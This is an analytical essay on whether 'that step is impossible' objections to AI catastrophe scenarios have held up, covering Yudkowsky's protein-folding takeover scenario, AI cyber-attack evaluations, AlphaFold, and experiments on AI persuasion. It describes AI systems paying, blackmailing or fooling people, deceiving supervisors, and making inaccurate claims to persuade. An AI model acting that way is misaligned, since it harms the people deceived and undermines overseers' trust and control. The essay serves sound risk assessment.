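# How well have "that step is impossible" objections to AI threat scenarios held up?

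## What is a feasibility objection, and when has one failed?

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often describe a series of steps, and critics often reply that one of the steps is impossible. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early example in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophic risks. He imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human that solves the protein folding problem and so can design proteins for particular jobs. The machine has laboratories make the molecules to order, finds a person to combine them, and ends up with molecular machines that build further machines. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week.

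A threat scenario is a described chain of events by which AI leads to a catastrophe. Each event in the chain is a step, such as solving protein folding or getting a stranger to cooperate. A feasibility objection is the claim that a particular step is impossible, used as a reason to doubt the scenario. A biochemist who thought protein folding was hopeless in 2006, and had never heard of the scenario, only held an opinion about biochemistry. That opinion became a feasibility objection when somebody used it to argue that the scenario was nothing to worry about. Many other objections don't dispute that the steps are possible. For example, a critic might accept that a machine could do everything in the scenario but doubt that it would ever have a reason to, which is a different argument and needs different evidence.

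### Four strengths of objection

"It can't be done" covers claims of very different strength, and much of the confusion in these debates comes from sliding between them.

| Strength | What the objector denies | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-principle claim | that any system could ever do the step | "No machine will ever talk a determined person round." | Any machine doing it, at any time |
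| Method claim | that a given kind of system can do it | "A program that predicts the next word can't plan an experiment." | A system of that kind doing it |
| Dated claim | that anyone will do it before a stated time | "No computer will predict protein shapes reliably before 2030." | Somebody doing it before then |
| Field claim | that success in tests carries over to real conditions | "It works in a tidy demonstration, not in a working laboratory." | Success under those real conditions |

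Researchers still make in-principle claims, as they did in the 1960s. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the "modal and universal" thesis that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning intelligence that matches a human's across the board. They offer it as an answer to the fear that humanity is building the tools of its own destruction. They argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a human mind in its natural and social surroundings because such systems are non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic system, what happens over time along one path differs from the average over all the possible paths.

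Landgrebe and Smith borrow an illustration from Ole Peters, who works on non-ergodic processes in economics. Each round, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the group as a whole seems to gain 5% a round. But over many rounds, a single player's wealth changes by the geometric mean of the factors, the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, which is about 0.95 a round, so almost everyone drifts towards ruin. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a program trained on past data from a non-ergodic process is not guaranteed to do well on what comes next.

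The guarantee is indeed missing, but a learner without one may still do well, so its absence doesn't show that the step is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith themselves hold that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and as materialists they cannot attribute this to anything outside physics. Their case depends on the further claim that neither people nor training algorithms will ever arrive at a good enough model, which the gambling example doesn't establish.

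Method claims are easier to test. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, tested a claim they draw from the linguist Noam Chomsky, that language models merely predict patterns and so cannot distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones. They trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on natural language and on artificially distorted versions of it. The models learned the natural version faster and better. Their final loss, a measure of prediction error, was up to 2.25 times as high on the distorted text, and was highest on reversed text. LSTMs, an older type of neural network, showed hardly any difference. These were single training runs reported with little statistical support, so the evidence is fairly thin. If the pattern is right, Chomsky's objection, which treats language models as one group, is wrong about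 GPT-2 and may be right about LSTMs.

### Four readings of "AI can't hack"

The same slide happens with much shorter sentences. Consider "AI can't hack".

In 2023, most hackers seemed to believe something close to this as an in-principle claim. Bugcrowd, a company that runs crowdsourced security testing, surveyed 1,000 of them, and its report *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2023) says that 72% "do not believe AI will ever replicate their human creativity". The press release, *Hackers Say Generative AI Unlikely to Replace Human Cybersecurity Skills* (2023), gives the same figure but drops the "ever", and at one point narrows "AI" to "generative AI", the kind that produces text and images. These changes turn the in-principle claim into a method claim.

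The press release also reports that 55% of respondents said generative AI could already outperform hackers or would do so within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% held both this view and the one held by the 72%. The two views can be consistent, because a machine might outperform a hacker without having similar creativity, but then the 72% figure is poor evidence that AI can't hack.

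The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has twice judged that AI was unlikely to reach certain cyber capabilities before a given date. In January 2024 it judged that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which the NCSC published in May 2025, said that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Neither judgement means "impossible", since the agency uses "unlikely" for a range of probabilities. The 2025 assessment also warned that technical surprise was likely, so a critic who cites it as proof that a step can't happen overstates it.

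In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI was admitting that it didn't know, and its statement becomes the field version of the objection only when someone else shortens it to "it can't".

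That April result refutes two of the four readings: the in-principle claim that no machine could ever break into a network, and the method claim that a language model can't because it only writes text. It does not refute the NCSC's 2025 forecast, because a simulation of a weakly defended network is not an advanced attack in the NCSC's sense. It does not refute the field claim either, though the case for it has been weakening. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC publicised a further result, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises. Two models had solved the hardest hacking test that AISI has built, with no planted flaw for them to find. Anyone defending the field claim now has to rely on the differences between that test and a live network.

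### Scoring an objection

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) developed tools for judging old forecasts about AI. The same tools can be applied to feasibility objections, because the paper counts a claim of impossibility as a prediction. The law of conservation of energy, for example, predicts that every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine will fail.

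The most useful rule from Armstrong and colleagues is to judge a prediction by the words its author used at the time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a paper comparing AI research to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues give him a lot of credit for expecting the optimism of the day to fade, thinking decent chess computers were a long way off, and seeing how much trouble ambiguous language would cause. He was often right for the right reasons. But he also wrote that nothing could be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess and had won at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this because the 1965 text strongly suggests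 a limit and people tend to misremember their own predictions as correct.

The rule also protects objectors. "A long way off" was a good prediction in 1965, and it still counts as one even if somebody later remembers it as "never". A paper like Dreyfus's contains several claims, and each should be judged separately.

Some objections have to be restated before any result could refute them. The philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that a formal system cannot prove. This puts no limit on what a machine can do, so Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction from it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment about whether a program that answers in Chinese understands Chinese, explicitly allows for a machine that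 behaves just like a person. It is therefore irrelevant as an objection to a step in a threat scenario, since a machine could break into a bank without understanding what a bank is. The aim in restating an objection is to find the most reasonable version that a result could refute, and Armstrong and colleagues warn against picking whichever version suits one's own side.

Landgrebe and Smith's thesis is a good test of the method. They distrust benchmarks, partly because test questions leak into training data and partly because many of the questions are bad. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 coding problems that a strong model kept failing, which found material flaws in 59.4% of them. A higher score on a familiar benchmark will therefore not persuade them, and there is no agreed standard for when a machine has reached "artificial general intelligence". But they also make a more definite prediction,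 that on fresh data withheld from training, machines will not cope with sequences they have never seen. They concede that models show measurable, if more modest, performance on tests designed to keep leaked questions out. That concession refutes the prediction if "cope" means having any success at all, but not if it means staying reliable however far conditions shift. The general thesis also hasn't been refuted, mostly because there is no agreement on what would refute it.

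Authors also shouldn't grade their own predictions. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers, who judged them true or weakly true in 42% of assessments. One review that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 out of 108, and another with 127 out of 147. Kurzweil was an optimist about AI, but there is no reason to think pessimists grade themselves more strictly. A verdict should therefore rest on a public result that other people can look up and dispute. The volunteers could not classify the statement in 11% of assessments, which suggests how much vagueness to expect.

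There are four possible verdicts. An objection has failed if a public result contradicts it under the conditions it specified, so success in a simulation doesn't refute a claim about the field, and a chess engine can't refute a claim about language models. An objection with a deadline held by its date if the deadline passed before any such result appeared. An objection is still standing if nothing has refuted it and no deadline has passed. It is untestable as worded if no result could count against it, even after a fair attempt to extract a testable claim.

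The NCSC's "unlikely to 2027" is one borderline case, because it could mean until 2027 begins or until it ends. At the start of December 2026, the claim therefore had either four weeks or thirteen months left. The NCSC has since published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028. The new forecast doesn't cancel the old one, and each is judged separately.

### Why "never" cannot win

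An objection that something can't be done by a certain date is proved right if the date passes and nobody has done it, even if someone succeeds later. An objection that something is impossible in principle has no deadline, so it can only be refuted or remain unrefuted. A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the Dreyfus study, noticed the same asymmetry, that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. A single success refutes the claim that something will never happen, but no number of failures can refute the claim that it someday will.

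In-principle claims can still be strong. The claim that perpetual motion is impossible has stood for a very long time and is backed by a law of physics. But these claims distort any count of how such objections have fared, because failure is the only final verdict they can receive. If one counts only the in-principle claims with a final verdict, all of them will have failed. Dated claims can distort the count in the opposite direction. A claim that something won't happen before next Tuesday is nearly always right, so a critic could build up a superb record by making such claims without knowing anything. How long a claim had to hold, and how fast the field was moving at the time, matter at least as much as the verdict.

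### Being right about the step is not enough

People often confuse whether an objection was right about the step with whether it was a good reason to doubt the scenario.

An objector can be right about a step and still have a poor argument against the scenario. Yudkowsky presented the protein route as merely one he had thought of, and added, "If one path is blocked, you choose another." On this view, a sound objection to protein folding removes only that route. But if an unnamed substitute can always replace a blocked step, no fact about chemistry or computers could count against the scenario, and its defender is no longer claiming anything definite. A better test of an objection is whether the other routes need the same step. An objection to one way of making molecules affects one route, while Landgrebe and Smith's objection, if correct, would block every route that begins with a machine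 of general intelligence.

An objector can also be wrong about the step while the scenario stays doubtful. AI systems have since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, and nobody has built the molecular machines at the end of the 2008 story. Anyone who dismissed the story because of protein structure prediction picked the wrong step, but that doesn't make the remaining steps any easier. (How much doubt a single weak step should pass on to the whole chain depends on how the probabilities combine.)

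Objections also differ in strength. The 2008 scenario has no date and concerns a machine far beyond human ability, so "language models can't do this" or "nobody will do this before 2027" could be true and barely weaken it. To rule out the scenario by attacking a single step, a critic has to show something close to impossibility in principle, for a step that every route requires. Those claims are the hardest to support. A company deciding how much to spend on network security next year may need only a well-founded claim about what won't happen by a certain date, and arguments about what machines could ever do are mostly irrelevant to its decision.

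## Was predicting protein structure out of reach?

The first technical step in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario was solving protein folding, and the later record on that step is unusually clear. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which a cell links in an order set by its DNA. The chain folds almost at once into a particular three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein can bind to and therefore what it does. In the 1950s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded proteins with chemicals and found that they returned to their proper shapes unaided. He concluded that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, so someone who knew the sequence should be able to predict the shape.

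*How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024), a history of the field for *Quanta Magazine*, separates three questions that are all called the "protein folding problem": what the folding code is, how the chain physically reaches its final shape, and whether anyone can predict that shape from the sequence. Yudkowsky's scenario requires solving the prediction problem and also its reverse, finding a sequence that will fold into something useful. People arguing about "folding" often didn't say which of these they meant.

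The best-known reason for pessimism is a calculation that the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal published in 1969. If a protein chain has 100 links and each link can sit in only three positions, the chain has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. At a trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take roughly 10^28 years, and the universe is only about 10^10 years old. Yet a real protein can fold in a thousandth of a second.

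Levinthal himself concluded that something must steer the chain towards its shape. His paradox rules out blind search both as an explanation of how proteins fold and as a way to predict their structure, but it leaves other methods open. Predicting where a marble dropped into a funnel will end up doesn't require listing its trillions of possible paths. It does require knowing the funnel's shape, and nobody knew the equivalent for proteins.

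### What the hardness proofs cover

A more formal reason for pessimism came from computer science. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has such a method.

The proofs about folding concern simplified models. In the most widely studied one, each amino acid is either water-repelling or not, and the chain lies on a grid. The energy drops by one for each pair of water-repelling amino acids that are next to each other on the grid but not in the chain. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard, both on a flat grid and in three dimensions.

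If the common belief about NP is right, any fast method will fail to find the best fold for some sequences. The proofs don't establish that those sequences are common, that any of them occur in living things, or that a fast method's answer would be far from the best one. They also assume that a protein always reaches its lowest possible energy, which real proteins don't have to do. Ron Unger and John Moult, who published an early proof of this kind in 1993, took it as a reason to think that natural folding is not a search for the lowest energy. By 1995 researchers had an approximation algorithm for a simplified model. The biophysicist Ken Dill called it "a very nice step forward in the computerology of proteins" in *Science*, as quoted in Istrail's *Protein Folding Quotes*.

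These limits apply to nature too. Finding the shortest network that connects a set of pegs is another NP-hard problem. Two academics once argued that NP-hard problems must be easy because a soap film stretched between the pegs finds the shortest one, but when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried it, he found that the films can get stuck in longer networks. Proteins can also get stuck, as in prion diseases, which involve proteins that have settled into a wrong but stable shape.

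### What people said before 2020

Yudkowsky gave his side of the argument in *That Alien Message*, a story he posted in May 2008. In it, humanity discovers that it lives inside a simulation run by slow-witted aliens. People solve the aliens' "equivalent of the protein folding problem" in about a century, which is a twentieth of a second for the aliens.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without "planet-sized supercomputers". He has said elsewhere that people disputed the point after he made it in 2008, but there doesn't seem to be a written record of anyone disputing it that year, so the claim rests on his recollection. Readers who commented on the story at the time mostly objected to other things, such as how much a mind could learn without doing experiments. One later reader did write that humans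 couldn't solve the aliens' folding problem if the aliens' physics allowed more powerful computation than ours, but that objection is about the story's fictional universe.

Some remarks that look like objections to predicting protein structure only described the state of the field. In a piece that Gizmodo carried, the biologist PZ Myers attacked Ray Kurzweil's idea that the genome would reveal how to simulate a brain. Myers wrote that "we haven't even solved the sequence-to-protein-folding problem", and called it an essential first step. That was accurate, and he didn't say that nobody would ever solve it.

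The fullest early record of real objections is a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), posted there, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Readers argued in the comments about whether an AI could design molecular machines without experiments, and protein folding became the test case.

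A researcher who worked on the motor proteins that carry cargo around cells argued that simulating a self-replicating machine would take too much computing time. Programs that simulated the folding of even short proteins from basic physical forces had to simplify heavily, for example by ignoring weak forces, so their results had only some probability of being right. A self-replicating machine would be far larger than a single protein. The researcher wrote that an AI a trillion times faster than all the world's computers combined "would still require decades, if not centuries of processing time" to simulate the creation of such a machine precisely.

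Another reader argued from complexity theory that protein folding models are "generally at least as bad as NP-hard", which "means that exponential improvement is unlikely". The reader thought each increase in computing power would probably bring less improvement than the one before.

Others in the thread gave most of the rebuttal. If folding is NP-hard and proteins fold anyway, then either physical processes can solve NP-hard problems, or the proofs describe some other problem, or natural folding relies on a method that works only on some proteins. A reader with a doctorate in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, chose the last of these, explaining that most random sequences produce "a gummy mess" and that evolution has selected, over a very long time, the few that fold the same way every time. Cells also destroy many of the chains that misfold, and they have other proteins that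 assist folding.

One commenter with a background in biology gave a good description of what would happen eight years later. The commenter agreed that building up from the atoms was hopeless, but compared folding to chess, which has roughly 10^68 possible positions by the commenter's count. No computer could store them all, yet computers beat the best human players by using "heuristics, approximations, sometimes machine learning". The commenter thought people might one day fold proteins the same way, by "generating useful rules of thumb, not by modeling each atom".

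The argument started again in 2013, in a discussion of a paper by Yudkowsky on runaway self-improvement. One reader suggested that "in the worst case, the protein folding could be a secure hash", though they thought this very unlikely. A secure hash is a function designed so that nobody can predict its output without running the whole calculation, and changing one character of the input scrambles the output completely. If folding were like that, no rule of thumb would help predict a protein's shape. The reader accepted the reply that evolution improves proteins through single mutations, which it couldn't do if every small change produced an unrelated shape.

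A different worry from the same discussion has held up better. Evolution can bypass the hard cases by discarding proteins that fold unreliably, since they are useless. But someone who wants a protein for an arbitrary new job might encounter those cases.

### Naam's argument was about something else

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam often comes up in discussions of this question, somewhat unfairly. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he tried to refute the idea that an AI could make itself vastly more intelligent in a very short time, and protein folding was one of his examples of a problem whose difficulty grows much faster than its size. In a 2014 follow-up, he wrote that "some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult". That is compatible with successful prediction in most other scenarios, and Naam pointed out that chemists use approximate methods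 because exact ones are hopeless.

His main calculation doesn't depend on proteins. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor better than itself by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The successor's own design would be better by the square root of that, about 1.19, and so on. Multiplying all the gains gives 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which equals 2, so the whole process stalls after one more doubling. (In the original version Naam had the first successor at only 70% of its designer's intelligence, and he later corrected it.)

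The conclusion depends on the assumed exponent and on the AI ending with no more hardware than it started with. Hertling, another novelist, replied to Naam in February 2014. He agreed that a sudden takeoff was unlikely, but thought an AI that spread to millions of computers could still leave people with a future they didn't control. They weren't arguing about whether computers could predict a protein's shape.

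### The result

The field had a good test of success in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started in the early 1990s and that is held every two years. Laboratories give the organisers protein structures they have determined by experiment but not yet published. The organisers release only the amino-acid sequences, research groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. Because the answers aren't public yet, nobody can fit a method to them. This addressed a real problem, since Saplakoglu reports that computational papers had regularly claimed to have solved folding. Moult told her that "'Random' is a good word" for the early CASP entries.

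Pessimism was reasonable in 2012. One promising approach compared the sequences of related proteins, on the theory that two amino acids that mutate together are probably touching in the folded shape. Until the early 2010s, predictions of which amino acids touched were right only 20% to 24% of the time. Then researchers noticed that their statistical methods were producing false contacts, a kind of error statisticians had known about for decades. With better statistics, accuracy reached 47% by 2016 and 70% by 2018. Much of this improvement came from correcting that error, whereas the complexity argument was about a shortage of computing power.

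The AI company Google DeepMind presented its neural network AlphaFold 2 in December 2020, at the end of the fourteenth contest, CASP14. DeepMind had trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that had grown from seven structures in 1971 to more than 140,000. CASP scores each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their true positions, and scores of around 90 are comparable with experiment. DeepMind reported a median of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category. Training took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors.

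Moult announced that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the problem. This did not contradict the 1993 proof, which he had helped to write, that folding is NP-hard, because the proof and the contest concerned different problems. AlphaFold 2's success still surprised specialists. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University who attended, told Saplakoglu that he was in shock and that "a lot of people were in denial".

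### Why the complexity argument failed

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern rebuts the general argument that computational complexity will keep AI weak. Most of the analysis also applies to protein folding.

Hardness proofs usually concern the worst case, and practical problems are usually much easier. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard NP-hard problem, yet programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. Gwern notes that by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Closing the remaining gap can take an enormous amount of computing, and few people need to. Similarly, a biologist who wants to know where a drug might bind doesn't need every atom in exactly the right place.

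A method can also do well by specialising. Sorting is faster when the items are known to be whole numbers, because that knowledge permits shortcuts. AlphaFold 2 similarly drew on the archive of solved structures and the sequences of related proteins. It used these examples to predict how natural proteins fold, which is a narrower problem than finding the lowest-energy fold of an arbitrary chain.

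Yudkowsky has argued that AlphaFold's success was predictable. He reasons that proteins fold reliably and evolution has repeatedly found new ones that work, so the relation between sequence and shape must be fairly regular, and a system with enough data should be able to learn it. A critic on LessWrong accepts the conclusion but rejects the reasoning. Evolution had billions of years and astronomical numbers of organisms to work with, so its success doesn't show that the problem is easy for anyone with limited resources. It also produced only a tiny, repetitive part of the space of possible sequences, built from a few thousand families of folds. On this view, AlphaFold succeeded because evolution had already narrowed the range of sequences, and nobody has solved the general problem, which the critic calls "the actual problem" and considers as intractable as ever.

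The critic is right about the general problem, and right that Yudkowsky's argument depends on some premise about which proteins are in question. But the critic goes too far in saying that a method specialised to evolved proteins is "guaranteed to fail" outside them. Protein designers now routinely use structure predictors to check sequences that evolution never produced, and many of those proteins fold as predicted. Designers tend to choose unusually stable and regular shapes, so this is weak evidence about arbitrary sequences. The scenario doesn't require arbitrary sequences, though, because a designer, human or machine, can discard any candidate whose shape is hard to predict. It remains uncertain whether the predictable proteins include any that can do what the designer wants.

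### What was still missing, and what has changed

AlphaFold 2 could predict the structures of most single natural proteins, but it relied on the sequences of related proteins, so it was weaker on proteins with few known relatives. Its confidence scores were low for long loops and for flexible regions, some of which have no single shape to predict. It also didn't show how the chain moves as it folds. One participant in the 2013 discussion described a laboratory that had altered a gene so that the cell built a protein much faster. Neighbouring sections of the chain then interfered with each other and the protein folded wrongly, although its sequence was unchanged. The anecdote is second-hand, but it illustrates how a protein's shape can depend on conditions as well as sequence.

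Researchers have narrowed several of these gaps. In 2022 Meta released ESMFold, which predicts a protein's shape without looking up related sequences, with some loss of accuracy. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2024, models proteins together with other molecules such as DNA and RNA. The assessors of the 2024 CASP contest found that predictors got the overall fold right for all the single-protein targets, but still made errors in irregular regions and where interactions changed a protein's shape. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, which generates the range of shapes a protein moves between. Saplakoglu reported in 2024 that no tool yet modelled proteins inside a living cell.

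Protein design has advanced just as fast. David Baker, a biochemist who had led the field in prediction with a program called Rosetta, received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for structure prediction. In January 2025, a team that included Baker reported that small computer-designed proteins had protected mice from lethal snake toxins. In results published later that year, between 10% and 100% of designs from BindCraft, a free program, bound to their intended target, depending on the target. A few years earlier, designers often had to test thousands of candidates to find one that worked.

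Sticking to a target is among the simpler things a protein can do. Nobody can yet describe an arbitrary chemical task and reliably get a protein that performs it in a cell. The molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenario depend on that ability, and laboratories still have to make and test the designs.

### Verdicts

| Objection | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Even a superintelligence would need planet-sized computers (2008, as Yudkowsky recalls it) | None | It would have failed, but there is no wording from the time to judge |
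| Folding is NP-hard, so rapid improvement is unlikely (2012) | Failed for natural proteins | Accuracy rose very quickly between 2012 and 2020 |
| Precise simulation of a self-replicating machine would take decades or more, even with vast computing power (2012) | Still standing | Nobody has done it, and AlphaFold doesn't simulate atoms |
| Folding might behave like a secure hash (2013) | Failed | Its author gave it up within the discussion, and AlphaFold learned the pattern |
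| Designing proteins for arbitrary jobs might run into the hard cases (2013) | Still standing | Designers succeed at a growing range of jobs, but not at arbitrary ones |
| Runaway self-improvement is too hard computationally (Naam, 2014) | Still standing | A result about proteins doesn't test it |

The 2012 complexity objection is the hardest to score fairly. Its premise was correct, since the simplified models are NP-hard, and its wording was "unlikely", not "impossible". The mistake was to infer the rate of progress on real proteins from a theorem about the worst case.

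As far as anyone knows, the simulation objection is right that protein folding can't be simulated precisely, but it was a poor reason to expect structure prediction to fail. The commenter who compared folding with chess agreed that nobody could work out a structure from the atoms up, and still expected approximations to succeed. Whether the objection is a good reason to doubt the molecular machines depends on whether building one requires simulating it precisely.

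## Could a machine change people's minds?

The machine in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario had to design proteins and also get somebody to mix the ingredients. Yudkowsky suggested that it could pay, blackmail or fool a stranger into doing so. Other threat scenarios require more persuasive machines. An AI might talk its supervisors into trusting it, or a government might use one to swing another country's elections. Critics reply that machines aren't persuasive enough for this, or that people are too hard to persuade.

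The bluntest objection is that text from a language model can't change people's minds. A more cautious critic accepts that it can, but doubts that a model could persuade people better than a skilled human. A political scientist is more likely to argue that no persuader, human or machine, can change people's views much on matters they care about. Someone who accepts every experimental result can still argue that persuasion that works on paid volunteers will fail on people who are free to stop reading.

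### Who made the objections

Few people, if any, seem to have written that machine-generated text can't persuade people at all. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) for the milder view that language models might not affect persuasion much. One possible reason is that advertisers, campaigners and governments have long been refining their methods, so a new tool might add very little.

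Evidence that people are hard to persuade predates chatbots. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on US campaigns and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Nine new experiments of their own also averaged zero. There were exceptions, which they described for campaigners in *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017). The organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition would have.

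Simon and Altay (2025) made a similar case about AI in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, arguing that people had overestimated its influence on elections and that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 never happened. In a shorter version for the Reuters Institute, they wrote that these systems "will not upend democracy anytime soon". In a later opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon granted that the most advanced models are persuasive. He still thought that a scenario in which they skew elections "isn't even close", because political views are hard to shift and attention is scarce.

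### The early experiments

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average relative to a control group that talked to the model about a neutral topic. The drop was about as large two months later.

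Researchers have since run more trials like it, and the average effect across nine of them is 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move someone whose answer is in the middle of a group past about two-thirds of it. People often care a good deal about the conspiracy theories they believe, so this result counts against the idea that nothing can change people's minds about such beliefs. But the chatbot was arguing for the truth, which a malicious persuader often wouldn't be.

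*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with human opponents in short online debates. Some opponents, human and machine, received personal data about the participant. In the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), with 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This is the same result as the reported 81% increase in odds (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%), because 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 without personal data had only a small lead, which could have been chance.

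This seemed to suggest that machines persuade by tailoring their arguments to the individual. A much larger study soon pointed elsewhere.

### What raised persuasion, and what it cost

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

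Giving the model personal data added less than one point. Model size mattered more, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. Later training had an even larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, and extra training for persuasion raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions. A group with little money could therefore have a persuasive model too.

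Most of these differences tracked how many checkable factual claims the model made. Among models that their developers had already trained extensively, that number explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who began by disagreeing. About 30% of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up produced more of them without making it more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of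 making so many claims.

### Against skilled humans

Earlier studies had conflicted on whether models or humans were more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. Another problem was that many of the human persuaders had no particular reason to try.

The main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders, using 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while human persuaders earned money for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with human persuaders. The gap was widest for wrong answers, at 45.7%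 against 35.4%. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, compared with 55.1% for those Claude was trying to mislead.

The result has several limits. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the humans, although it was better than they were at misleading people. Claude's lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. Quiz takers who had apparently seen through one of Claude's wrong answers became much less willing to follow it afterwards, whereas catching out a human made no difference. This matters for scenarios in which an AI has to deceive the same supervisor for months. Few people are attached to their answers in a trivia quiz, so the result may also not carry over to beliefs they hold firmly.

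Argyle reviewed the new research in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025) and concluded that AI was "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader" on the average political issue. That was a fair reading of the evidence, since nobody had yet tested the models against experts who were trying hard to win.

Six months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had done so in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports three experiments on political attitudes with several leading models. The human experts had advance notice of the issues and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves. The table shows how far each group shifted attitudes on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved people.

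| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

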